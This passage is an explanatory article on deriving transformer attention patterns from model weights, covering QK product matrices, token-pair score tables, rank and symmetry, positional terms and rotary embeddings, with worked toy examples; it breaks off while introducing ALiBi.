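# Computing attention patterns from transformer weights, and what softmax normalisation does to them

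## What an attention head computes and how its pattern can be found

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. It moves information between positions in a text. For each position, the head assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to that position and to every earlier one. These attention weights sum to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each position. The head's attention pattern on a text is the table of all these weights.

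Researchers find such patterns in two ways. They can run the model on sample text and save the patterns that arise, which gives recorded attention. Or they can multiply together the matrices that the model learned in training and obtain a formula for the scores behind the patterns, which gives weight-derived attention. ("Weight" in this last name means a parameter of the model, one of the numbers that training sets, and has nothing to do with attention weights.)

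Recorded and derived attention patterns both come from the model's parameters, because the model uses them to compute attention whenever it runs on a text (a forward pass). Recording gives the researcher measurements on the texts that somebody chose to run, whereas derivation gives a formula that the researcher can apply to any token and any position, including combinations that never occurred in those texts.

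### From text to attention pattern

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model starts with the vectors for the tokens in the text. Some models, such as GPT-2, add a learned vector for each token's position. The model then carries one vector at each position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

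Write x_i for the residual stream vector at position i, as a row of numbers. The head's query matrix W_Q turns it into a much shorter vector, the query q_i = x_i W_Q. The key matrix W_K turns the vector at position j into a key of the same length, k_j = x_j W_K. That length is the head dimension, d_head, and is often 64 or 128. The head compares a query with a key by their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by the square root of the head dimension gives the attention score:

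s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head = x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T / √d_head

Here T stands for the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. Position i is the query position, for which the head is computing an output, and position j is the key position, from which it may draw information. The division matters mostly for training. Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that it keeps the gradients, which training uses to adjust the parameters, from vanishing in the next step.

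A model that learns to predict the next token must not draw on tokens further along, or it could simply copy the answer. The causal mask prevents this. In the formulation of *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), the mask sets a score to minus infinity wherever the key position comes after the query position. A function called softmax then converts the row of scores for each query position into attention weights, by exponentiating every score and dividing by the total:

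A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_ii))

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later positions receive no weight and drop out of the sum.

The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O determine what the head takes from each key position and adds to the residual stream at the query position.

In a toy example, the residual stream has two entries, the head dimension is 1, and the model has no information about position. The embeddings are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "sat". W_Q is the column (1, 1) and W_K is the column (−1, 1). On the text "the cat sat", the query at "sat" is 1 + 1 = 2, and the keys are −1 for "the", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "sat". Multiplying the query by each key gives scores of −2, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 0.135, 7.389 and 1, which add up to 8.524. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives attention weights of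 about 0.016, 0.867 and 0.117, so most of the attention from "sat" goes to "cat".

That calculation does not use W_V or W_O. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that which positions a head draws from is independent of what it moves from them. They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which someone runs a model twice, first to collect the attention patterns and then with those patterns held fixed. If the model has only attention layers, and layer normalisation (a rescaling step) is ignored, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity is in the patterns. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) goes further and calls the half of the head that computes the pattern already legible, because anyone can plot a pattern and read it, and the half that moves information opaque. That is fair for one pattern on one text, but the plot does not show what the head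 would do on another text.

### Multiplying the matrices out

The score formula uses W_Q and W_K only through their product, so an analyst can replace them with a single matrix, W_QK = W_Q W_K^T. Multiplying this matrix by one residual stream vector on the left and another on the right gives their score before the division. In the toy head, W_QK has the rows (−1, 1) and (−1, 1). With "sat" on the left and "cat" on the right, this gives 2, as before, without computing a query or key.

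No practical implementation computes attention by first multiplying W_Q and W_K into a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues call the idea "horribly inefficient". Their models typically have 12 heads of dimension 64, and so a residual stream of 768 entries. At that size, one head's W_Q and W_K together hold 98,304 numbers, while their product holds 589,824. The product matrix is a tool for analysis, equivalent to what the model does.

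Vectors here are rows, and the attention score includes the division by √d_head, but conventions differ between papers. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits* also uses the product W_Q W_K^T, but refers to destination and source tokens instead of query and key positions. Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so the same matrix becomes W_Q^T W_K. Some authors also use "score" for the dot product before the division.

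### What recording gives

Researchers first found attention patterns by recording them. In Kadem and Zheng's account, visualisation tools such as Vig's (2019) plotted which tokens each head attended to, and Clark and colleagues (2019) found heads with apparent grammatical roles. One linked verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", and another linked pronouns to the nouns they stand for, such as "her" to "lawyer".

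This method works in any layer of any model that a researcher can run, and the saved pattern includes every influence on the head, including position and earlier layers. Researchers still use it routinely. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) searched a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters for a previous-token head, one that attends mainly to the token just before. They averaged recorded attention over many inputs, once with sequences of random tokens and once with sequences from the dataset. One head stood out, with around 60% of its attention on the previous position. An average over that one distance doesn't show what the other 40% or so went to.

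Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, name three drawbacks of judging heads by their behaviour on chosen inputs. A head can behave differently on different inputs, so the sample may miss some of its functions. A complete survey could require running the model over its whole training corpus, which takes a lot of computation and is impossible without the data. The examples that activate a head strongly are also often hard to interpret and can mislead. Elhelo and Geva conclude that researchers should read heads from their parameters, but their own method reads only the value and output matrices, so it shows what a head writes and not where it attends.

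### What derivation gives

The same method, applied to the query and key matrices, gives a score for any pair of tokens. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) applied it to the first layer of GPT-2, whose tokeniser splits many words into fragments. They fixed "iens" as the query token and, without running the model on any text, calculated the part of the score that comes from token embeddings for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In one head the top token was " sap", which completes "sapiens", and the second was "Al", which completes "Aliens".

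Recording attention patterns as a model reads text cannot cover every combination of tokens and positions. Elhage and colleagues worked with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and texts of up to 2,048 positions. This gives 2.5 billion ordered token pairs and about 2.1 million pairs of query and key positions, or about five quadrillion combinations. Ordinary text contains a tiny fraction of these, and common words appear in it far more often than rare ones. A formula for the scores treats rare and common tokens alike. However, it does not show which combinations occur in text, and a striking score between two tokens that never appear in the same text has no effect on the model's behaviour.

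In practice, the two methods tend to be used together. Bushnaq and colleagues found their previous-token head by recording attention, then split W_Q and W_K into simple pieces and calculated from the parameters how strongly each pair of pieces interacts at each distance between tokens. The calculation took one statistic from data, the sign of each piece's average activation. One pair interacted most strongly at short distances in several heads. When they removed that pair's query piece and recorded attention again, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had shown it.

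How much can be derived from the weights alone depends on the layer. In the first layer, the scores can be calculated exactly from the parameters, because the residual stream at each position contains only the token's embedding and, in some models, a position vector. The score between two positions therefore depends only on those positions and the tokens there, not on the rest of the text. Most models apply layer normalisation to the layer's input, which complicates the formula but adds no dependence on other tokens, since each vector it acts on in the first layer is determined by one token and its position.

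The pattern also depends on which tokens are present. If "cat" is removed from the toy text, leaving "the sat", the scores at "sat" are still −2 for "the" and 0 for "sat" itself. But the sum in the softmax loses its largest term, so the attention weight from "sat" to itself rises from 0.117 to 0.881. Elhage and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, an attention weight is a function of all the tokens from the start of the text up to the query position. In later layers, even the scores depend on other tokens, because earlier heads have moved information from other positions into the vectors that the head compares.

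Neither method shows whether a pattern matters for the model's final prediction. Kadem and Zheng report that Jain and Wallace (2019) found very different attention distributions that led to identical predictions, and that Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing highly attended tokens often had little effect. Those results concern attention weights themselves, so they apply to an exactly derived pattern as much as to a recorded one. To establish that a pattern matters, researchers have to intervene, as Bushnaq and colleagues did.

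### Why the models are small

Much of the work on deriving attention patterns from weights uses models too simple for practical use. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, the blocks that process each position separately between attention layers. GPT-3, which they use for comparison, has 96 layers and alternates attention layers with MLP layers. They describe leaving out the MLP layers as a major weakness of their work. But in a one-layer model of this kind, all the attention scores follow exactly from the parameters.

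Attention patterns are also easier to check when a model has few possible inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one-layer, one-head models to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The vocabulary has 64 tokens and the residual stream has 32 entries. They repeated the training with 151 random seeds so that their findings would not depend on a single run. Each model has only 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and a computer can run them all. Recorded attention can therefore cover every input instead of the usual sample. A researcher can compare all of it with derived attention, and can even prove statements about the model's accuracy over all inputs. Gross and colleagues chose four positions because that was the longest sequence for which an exhaustive check was feasible; with five,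 the number of inputs passes one billion.

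## Attention scores for every pair of tokens

Attention scores are easiest to derive in a model with one attention layer, no information about position and no layer normalisation. The score for two positions then depends only on the tokens at those positions, so an analyst can calculate it for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary.

Elhage and colleagues introduced this way of reading a head in 2021. They say much of the mathematics appeared in earlier work, and they see their contribution as using it to reverse-engineer models. Later work that reads heads from their parameters, such as Elhelo and Geva's, builds on this formulation.

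### Deriving the table

Write E for the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token, and e_a for the row that belongs to token a. If token a is at position i and token b is at position j, the residual stream vectors x_i and x_j in this model are simply e_a and e_b. The score formula then becomes

s(a, b) = e_a W_Q W_K^T e_b^T / √d_head

The two middle matrices form W_QK, so this is e_a W_QK e_b^T / √d_head, one number for one pair of tokens. Putting the whole embedding matrix in place of the single rows gives the numbers for all pairs at once:

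S = E W_QK E^T / √d_head

Each entry of the score table S, in row a and column b, is the score for query token a and key token b. Elhage and colleagues do not divide the scores by the square root of the head dimension, which multiplies every entry by the same factor (8 for a head dimension of 64) and does not change their order.

For the toy head with the tokens "the", "cat" and "sat", the table has nine entries:

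| Query token | Key "the" | Key "cat" | Key "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| "cat" | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| "sat" | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The last row holds the three scores calculated earlier for "the cat sat". For any other text made of these tokens, the analyst looks up the entry for each pair of positions and discards those that the causal mask hides. The table is asymmetric. The score is 1 when "the" is the query and "cat" is the key, but −1 when the roles are swapped. The table needs both entries because either token can come later in a text.

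When Kamoda and colleagues ranked all tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary for the fragment "iens", they were calculating one row of such a table.

### Why the product is the object to interpret

A model stores W_Q and W_K separately, so it is tempting to study them separately. But many different pairs of matrices produce exactly the same head. Take any invertible matrix M with d_head rows and columns. Replace W_Q by W_Q M, and W_K by W_K M^−T, where M^−T is the transpose of M's inverse. The new product is

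(W_Q M)(W_K M^−T)^T = W_Q M M^−1 W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T

M and its inverse cancel, so W_QK and every score on every text stay the same. In the toy head, M is a single number. With M = 5, W_Q changes from (1, 1) to (5, 5) and W_K from (−1, 1) to (−0.2, 0.2). The query at "sat" rises from 2 to 10, the key at "cat" falls from 1 to 0.2, and their product is still 2.

With a head dimension of 64, M can also mix the 64 entries of a query. If the third entry of the query vector were large for verbs, an equivalent version of the same head could spread that property over all 64 entries. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues advise against interpreting individual entries of queries and keys. Some models add bias vectors to queries and keys, but these do not remove the freedom. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that every score stays the same if M acts on the biases along with the matrices.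 Each head has its own M, according to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), and heads in the same layer can also be swapped without changing the output.

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculated the share of query and key parameters that this freedom makes redundant. It is half for a single head as wide as the residual stream, and 1/(2H) for H heads that divide that width between them. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer. M has 4,096 entries and a head's W_Q and W_K have 98,304 in total, so the share is 1/24, or about 4%. Although this share is small, changing M can change every entry of both matrices. Training doesn't settle the choice of M either. Morrow notes that plain gradients don't point along these redundant directions, but optimisers with momentum can still move the parameters along them.

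W_Q alone determines which part of a residual stream vector affects the query, namely the part in the subspace spanned by W_Q's columns. M does not change this subspace. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses such subspaces to measure how closely heads in GPT-2 small are related. But finding which key tokens score highly for a given query token requires both W_Q and W_K.

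Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) explains that the rotation acts on the entries of a query two at a time, so M may only rotate and rescale within each pair. For a head dimension of 64, M has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096.

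### Size and rank in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a residual stream of 768 entries and heads of dimension 64. Its token-pair score table has 50,257 × 50,257 entries, or about 2.5 billion for each head. At four bytes per number, one table takes up about 10 gigabytes. (GPT-2 also uses positions, layer normalisation and biases, so the table covers only part of its scores, but the size is the same.)

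The table contains far less information than its size suggests. Its formula can be regrouped as

S = (E W_Q)(E W_K)^T / √d_head

E W_Q has 50,257 rows and 64 columns and holds the query vector of every token. E W_K has the same shape and holds the key vectors. Together they contain about 6.4 million numbers, which take up about 26 megabytes. Any of the 2.5 billion attention scores can be computed exactly from these two matrices by taking the dot product of a row of E W_Q and a row of E W_K and dividing by 8.

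The rank of a table is the number of independent rows needed to produce all its rows as weighted sums. Each row of S is a weighted sum of the 64 rows of (E W_K)^T, with weights given by the query vector, so S has rank at most 64. The toy table has rank 1 because all its rows are multiples of (−1, 1, 0). That head can rank the key tokens in one order, or in the reverse order if a query is negative, but it cannot give the query tokens "the" and "sat" unrelated patterns of scores. A head in GPT-2 small can combine 64 such patterns, which allows much more variety, but far less than if it could choose all 50,257 scores freely for every query token.

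The rank limit applies to W_QK as well. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that not every matrix of the right size can be the product of a head's W_Q and W_K, so training W_QK directly without enforcing the limit would produce a different class of model. A head in GPT-2 small has 98,304 query and key parameters, of which 4,096 are redundant. Once the embeddings are fixed, the remaining 94,208 degrees of freedom determine the whole table.

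### Using the table without building it

The amount of computation needed depends on the order of multiplication. To get the row for one query token, the analyst computes its query vector, multiplies it by the key vectors of all tokens and divides by 8. Once the key vectors have been computed, this takes about 3.2 million multiplications, which a laptop does almost instantly. A column works the same way, with one key vector and all the query vectors. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such matrices in factored form wherever possible, and say that the right algorithm can make a calculation that is painfully slow on a graphics processor instantaneous on an ordinary one.

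The interpretability library TransformerLens follows the same principle. Its source code, shown in *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025), represents a matrix as the product of two factors. According to a comment in the code, computing the full product takes a lot of computation and can use a lot of memory. When a user multiplies the factored matrix by a vector, the code applies the factors one after the other without forming the full product.

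Finding the largest entries in the whole table takes more arithmetic, because any pair could be among them. The main obstacle is memory, so the analyst works in blocks. A block of 1,000 query tokens produces about 50 million scores, or 200 megabytes. After each block, the analyst keeps only the highest scores found so far, for example the top 100. The list is complete after 51 blocks. The analyst can also skip some pairs, because a dot product can never exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the lengths of a query and a key, multiplied together and divided by 8, come to less than the lowest score on the list, that pair cannot qualify.

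A list of the largest entries can still be a poor summary of what a head does. Elhelo and Geva give two reasons, writing about the corresponding table for the value and output matrices. Tokens with long embedding vectors tend to get high scores whatever the head does, and the top entries may all come from a few tokens or even a single row. They instead took the top entries for the tokens whose embeddings the head's matrix lengthened most, relative to their original length. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, the two selections overlapped by only about 1% on average.

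Both objections also apply to attention scores. Doubling the length of a token's embedding doubles its score with every other token, whether it is the query or the key. A model without normalisation does compute those high scores, but they reflect the embedding as much as the head. Elhage and colleagues used models with layer normalisation, so they applied it to every embedding before computing the table.

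A singular value decomposition summarises the whole table by splitting it into a sum of components. Each component gives every token one number as a query and another as a key. To each entry of the table, it adds the query token's number times the key token's number, multiplied by the component's singular value. A head of dimension 64 has at most 64 components. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, their components account for most of the table.

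Decomposing a table of 2.5 billion entries directly would be very slow, so the code in TransformerLens decomposes each of the two factors, combines the small inner parts into a 64 by 64 matrix, and decomposes that. The small matrix has the same singular values as the full table, apart from zeros. A shorter method gives the singular values alone. If Q = E W_Q and K = E W_K, the singular values of the table are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the 64 by 64 matrix (Q^T Q)(K^T K), divided by √d_head. In the toy example, Q^T Q is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and K^T K is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the single component has a strength of √12, or about 3.46.

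The eigenvalues of the table itself are even easier to find, because QK^T and the reverse product K^T Q have the same eigenvalues apart from zeros. This shortcut does not work for singular values or for the Frobenius norm, which measures a matrix's overall size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the toy example, K^T Q is −1 + 1 + 0 = 0, although the table is not zero. Elhage and colleagues made this mistake in their software when calculating Frobenius norms. In a later correction, co-author Chris Olah reported that it affected one diagram, about a two-layer model, whose heads interact more than the original version had shown.

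### Skip-trigrams and copying

Elhage and colleagues applied the method to their one-layer models, using two tables for each head. The token-pair score table shows which key tokens score highest for each query token. The other table, computed from the value and output matrices, shows how attending to a key token changes the model's prediction of the next token. It has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, since any token can be attended to and any can be predicted.

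Reading the two tables together gives skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens in which the first can be anywhere earlier in the text. The key token is the earlier one, the query token is the current one, and the head makes a third token more or less likely to come next. In one example from the paper, "Israel" appears earlier in the text, the current token is "K", and the head raises the probability of "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament.

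Most heads used much of their capacity for copying, which means making a token more likely after attending to an earlier occurrence of it. The value and output matrices raise the probability of the attended token, while the query and key matrices restrict attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. For example, if "lambda" appeared earlier in a text and the current tokens are a dollar sign and a backslash, as in the typesetting language LaTeX, the head predicts "lambda" again. The tokeniser often has a single token for a name with a space before it but splits the name when the space is missing. Some heads do a subtler kind of copying in this case, attending from the fragment "R" back to " Ralph" and predicting "alph".

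Elhage and colleagues counted the copying heads using the eigenvalues of the value-output table. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own probability when the head attends to it. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with their inspection of the tables. They regard this measure as strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely when the head attends to them.

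### Errors that follow from using two tables

The same tables revealed mistakes that would be hard to explain from the model's output alone. Suppose one head has learned that "keep … in" often continues with "mind", and that "keep … at" often continues with "bay". Both "in" and "at" must then have high attention scores for "keep", and the value-output table must make both "mind" and "bay" more likely when the head attends to "keep". But the value-output table does not depend on the query token, so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

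Suppose the attention weight from either preposition to "keep" is 0.5, and full attention to "keep" adds 4 to the model's scores for both "mind" and "bay". The head then adds 2 to both scores after either preposition. Changing the attention weight from "in" would strengthen or weaken both continuations together. Elhage and colleagues describe this restriction as replacing a function of three tokens, f(a, b, c), with a product f_1(a, b) f_2(a, c), where a is the key token, b the query token and c the predicted token. No choice of f_1 and f_2 can raise only the two correct phrases.

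"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls these errors bugs, though it suggests that the model probably gains more from the correct phrases than it loses from the wrong ones. The paper's examples are slightly cherry-picked, but it reports that such errors are very common in the tables. It does not measure how much the errors reduce accuracy. The reduction may be small, because another head, or the direct effect of the current token on the prediction, can correct one head's mistake by making "bay" less likely after "in".

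### Reading the tables

Multiplying out the matrices replaces parameters that mean nothing individually with numbers about identifiable tokens, but the result is still hard to understand. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding the weights of a giant linear regression, or knowing what it means to query a large database. They write that how the model works is not a mystery, but that it contains far too much for anyone to hold in their head. They hoped that a suitable decomposition would help to summarise the tables, but did not claim to have found the right one. The difficulty comes partly from the size of the vocabulary. In the models that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four integers, the table has only 64 rows and 64 columns, so a single picture can show all of it.

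Individual entries can also be misleading. The model may use the relationship between two tokens even if one head gives the pair a low score, because another head may already attend to the same token and have the same effect. The strength of a skip-trigram also varies, because the attention weight behind it depends on the other tokens in the text.

Elhage and colleagues also warn that scores for different query tokens are not comparable, because softmax normalises each row separately, and they see no clearly right way to rescale the rows. This affects their own examples, which list the query tokens with the highest scores for a chosen key token and so compare entries from different rows of S. A query token can rank high on such a list because its scores are high for all key tokens, and it may then give the chosen one very little attention. Ranking key tokens within one row avoids this problem.

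## Adding position to the scores

A token-pair score table gives two tokens the same score whether they are adjacent or a thousand positions apart, so it isn't enough for a head that has to attend to the previous token. Transformers encode position by adding position vectors to the embeddings, rotating queries and keys, or subtracting from each score a penalty that grows with distance.

### Position vectors and the four terms

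Suppose that token a is at position i and token b at position j. In the first layer, and leaving layer normalisation aside, the head then compares the vectors e_a + p_i and e_b + p_j, where p_i is the vector for position i. Putting these sums into the score formula and multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

s_ij = (e_a W_QK e_b^T + e_a W_QK p_j^T + p_i W_QK e_b^T + p_i W_QK p_j^T) / √d_head

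The token-token term, e_a W_QK e_b^T, is the entry from the token-pair score table. The position-position term, p_i W_QK p_j^T, depends only on the two positions, so a head can use it to attend to the previous position or the first one, whatever tokens are there.

The other two terms mix tokens with positions. The token-position term, e_a W_QK p_j^T, can make a query token attend more to certain positions, as when a comma attends to the start of the text. The position-token term, p_i W_QK e_b^T, can make a query position attend more to certain tokens, as when late positions attend to full stops.

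*Geometry without Position?* (2026) gives the same expansion and treats every term except token-token as a source of spatial bias. That is misleading for the position-token term. Each row of an attention pattern has a single query position, so within a row this term varies only with the key token, not with the key's position.

No term depends on both tokens and both positions, so a head in such a model cannot give " sap" a high score for "iens" only when the two are adjacent. It can add a bonus for the token pair to a bonus for adjacency. Because softmax exponentiates the sum, the effects of the two bonuses on the attention weight multiply.

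This restriction makes the scores much easier to tabulate, because four tables cover every combination of tokens and positions. For GPT-2, the token-token table contains nearly all the entries. Kamoda and colleagues use this expansion for GPT-2 and add two terms for biases.

### A worked example

This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and three positions, numbered 0 to 2. The residual stream has six entries, one for each token and one for each position. Each embedding or position vector is one-hot, with a 1 in its own entry and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying it by W_Q or W_K picks out one row of the matrix. The head dimension is 2, and W_Q already includes the division by √2.

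A query from token C at position 2 uses the rows q_C = (1, 0) and q_2 = (0, 1) of W_Q. The rows of W_K are k_A = (2, 1), k_B = (0, 0) and k_C = (−1, 0) for the tokens, and k_0 = (0, 0), k_1 = (0, 2) and k_2 = (1, 0) for the positions. Each term in the score is the dot product of one query row and one key row. For A at position 0, the token-token term is q_C · k_A = 2 and the position-token term is q_2 · k_A = 1. Both terms with k_0 are zero, so the score is 3.

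| Text | Key | Token-token | Token-position | Position-token | Position-position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | A at 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A B C | B at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A B C | C at 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B A C | B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B A C | A at 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B A C | C at 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping A and B changes the scores from 3, 2, 0 to 0, 5, 0. A still gets 3 points from its own key row, and it now also gets the 2 points for position 1, which B had before the swap. B scores 0 at position 0 because its only points came from its position.

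One-hot vectors keep tokens and positions in separate entries, so training could change one term without changing the others. In a trained model, token embeddings and position vectors usually overlap in the same few hundred dimensions. The four terms still sum exactly to the score, but a change to W_QK that strengthens one of them will generally change the others too.

### How a head can find the previous position

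The toy head favours position 1 because k_1 happens to have a high dot product with q_2. A previous-token head needs a rule that works from every query position, and the position vectors of the original transformer (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017) make such a rule easy to write down. The vector for position i consists of pairs (cos ωi, sin ωi), each with a different frequency ω. Moving back one position rotates each pair by its angle ω, whatever the starting position. *Linear Relationships in the Transformer's Positional Encoding* (Denk) discusses how, for a fixed offset, a single matrix converts the vector for any position into the vector that many positions away.

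For one pair and a step of one position back, the matrix has the rows (cos ω, −sin ω) and (sin ω, cos ω). Multiplying it out gives

(cos ωi, sin ωi) → (cos ω(i − 1), sin ω(i − 1))

If W_QK contains such a block for every pair, then p_i W_QK = p_(i−1). The position-position term becomes the dot product of p_(i−1) and p_j, which is the sum of cos ω(i − 1 − j) over all frequencies ω. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at j = i − 1, the previous position.

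With two frequencies, 1 and 0.1 radians per position, the sum is 2 for the previous position, about 1.54 for the current position and for two positions back, and about 0.56 for three back. Multiplying W_QK by 10 widens the gap between the previous position and its neighbours from about 0.46 to 4.6. A block for a different offset would pick out that offset instead. Each frequency uses two of the head's dimensions, so a head of dimension 64 can handle at most 32 frequencies this way.

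GPT-2's design doesn't force its learned position vectors into this shape, although training produces something partly similar. A previous-token head also doesn't strictly need a matrix that rotates vectors. A symmetric W_QK gives positions i and i − 1 the same score whichever of them is the query, but the causal mask stops the earlier position from attending to the later one. Li (2026) tested this in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* using two-layer models with learned position vectors. When a training penalty forced W_QK to be almost symmetric, the models still formed strong previous-token heads, but they took about 1,740 steps to learn the task instead of 600.

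### Centring the position vectors

The four terms add up to a definite score, but how the score is divided among them is partly arbitrary. Adding any vector v to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves every sum e_a + p_i unchanged, and therefore every score, but can change all four terms. A large position-position term may therefore reflect only a component that all position vectors share.

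Centring removes this ambiguity by choosing v to be the average position vector, p̄:

e_a + p_i = (e_a + p̄) + (p_i − p̄)

The leftover position vectors, p_i − p̄, describe how each position differs from the average one. They sum to zero, and their total squared length is the smallest that any choice of v can give.

In the worked example, the full query is q_C + q_2 = (1, 1), and its dot products with k_0, k_1 and k_2 are 0, 2 and 1, which average 1. Moving this average into the token part raises the contributions of A, B and C from 3, 0 and −1 to 4, 1 and 0, and lowers those of the positions to −1, 1 and 0. The scores are the same as before. For A B C they are 4 − 1, 1 + 1 and 0 + 0, or 3, 2 and 0, and for B A C they are 1 − 1, 4 + 1 and 0 + 0, or 0, 5 and 0.

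Gross and colleagues used centring in their models that find the largest of four integers. These models give their answer at the last position, so only one query position matters, and its position vector can be included entirely in the query token's part. Centring the key positions then leaves two tables, one for each pair of query token and key token and one for each pair of query token and key position.

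The entries in the position table had an average size of 0.31, while the score in the token table rose by about 1.24 for each step up in the key integer. Setting the position table to zero barely changed mean accuracy, which went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The task partly explains this, since the largest of four numbers does not depend on their order. Position is much more useful in a language model, where the entries in the position table may be larger even after the vectors are centred.

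### Rotary embeddings: one table per offset

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position embedding, which *TriAttention* (2026) describes as the dominant method in modern language models. The model computes the query and the key from the token vectors alone, splits the entries of each into pairs, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, adding nothing to the residual stream.

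Write R_i for the matrix that performs all these turns at position i. The score is

s_ij = (e_a W_Q R_i)(e_b W_K R_j)^T / √d_head

= e_a W_Q R_i R_j^T W_K^T e_b^T / √d_head

= e_a W_Q R(i − j) W_K^T e_b^T / √d_head

The last step works because transposing a rotation reverses it. R_i R_j^T turns each pair forward by i steps and back by j steps, which leaves a turn of i − j steps. The dot product of two rotated vectors therefore depends only on their relative position, even though each vector depends on its absolute position, as noted in the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026).

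With the whole embedding matrix in place of single rows, this becomes a token-pair score table for each offset:

S(offset) = E W_Q R(offset) W_K^T E^T / √d_head

At offset 0 the rotation has no effect, so the table is the same as for a model without positions. A text of 2,048 positions involves 2,048 tables, one for each offset, but the analyst can compute them all from the two factors E W_Q and E W_K by rotating the query vectors before taking dot products.

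The pairs turn at very different speeds. In the usual design, pair r turns by 10,000^(−2r/d_head) radians per position, with r counted from 0. For a head dimension of 64, the fastest pair completes a full turn in about six positions and the slowest in about 47,000.

A head of dimension 2 has a single pair of coordinates. Suppose this pair rotates by 90 degrees per position, with q_C = (1, 0) and k_A = (2, 1) from the worked example and the position rows dropped. At offsets 0, 1, 2 and 3, the rotated query is (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and its score with A is 2, 1, −2 and −1. The query from C at position 2 therefore gives A a score of −2 in the text A B C and 1 in B A C.

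B scores 0 at every offset because its key is zero, and rotating a zero vector leaves it zero. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) makes the general point that removing the token content from a rotary model's queries and keys also removes the positional signal, so attention becomes uniform over the visible positions. A rotary head therefore has no position-position term that an analyst could isolate by removing the token content.

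In return, each token pair has its own profile over distance. *TriAttention* writes the score as a sum of cosines, here before division by √d_head:

score = sum over pairs r of |q_r| |k_r| cos(ω_r × offset + φ_r)

q_r and k_r are the parts of the query and key in pair r before rotation, ω_r is the pair's speed, and φ_r is the angle between the two parts. In the first layer, the analyst can compute all of these from the parameters after choosing two tokens. A rotary head can therefore favour " sap" before "iens" at a distance of one without favouring it at other distances, which added position vectors do not allow. The score also need not fall with distance. In the toy head, A scores higher at offset 3 than at offset 2, and *LLM Biases* (2026) concludes that rotary embeddings do not imply a preference for recent or early positions.

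The formula excludes absolute position from the first layer's scores, but not from the rest of the model. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) identifies two ways it enters. Later tokens can attend to more positions, which affects their attention weights through softmax, and earlier layers can write positional information into the residual stream.

Some models rotate only part of each query and key. The score is then the sum of a table that does not depend on position and a rotary part that does. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) separated the two in a head that helps predict closing brackets, where each query and key has 64 rotated and 192 unrotated entries. On generated strings of brackets, the head's highest attention weight fell on the matching opening bracket in 17.6% of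 cases. Using only the unrotated entries gave 15.3%, and using only the rotated ones gave 0.04%. The head's attention to the matching bracket therefore depended mostly on content.

### A fixed distance penalty

ALiBi, a method by Press and colleagues (2022), changes the score directly:

s_ij = e_a W_QK e_b^T / √d_head − m(i − j)

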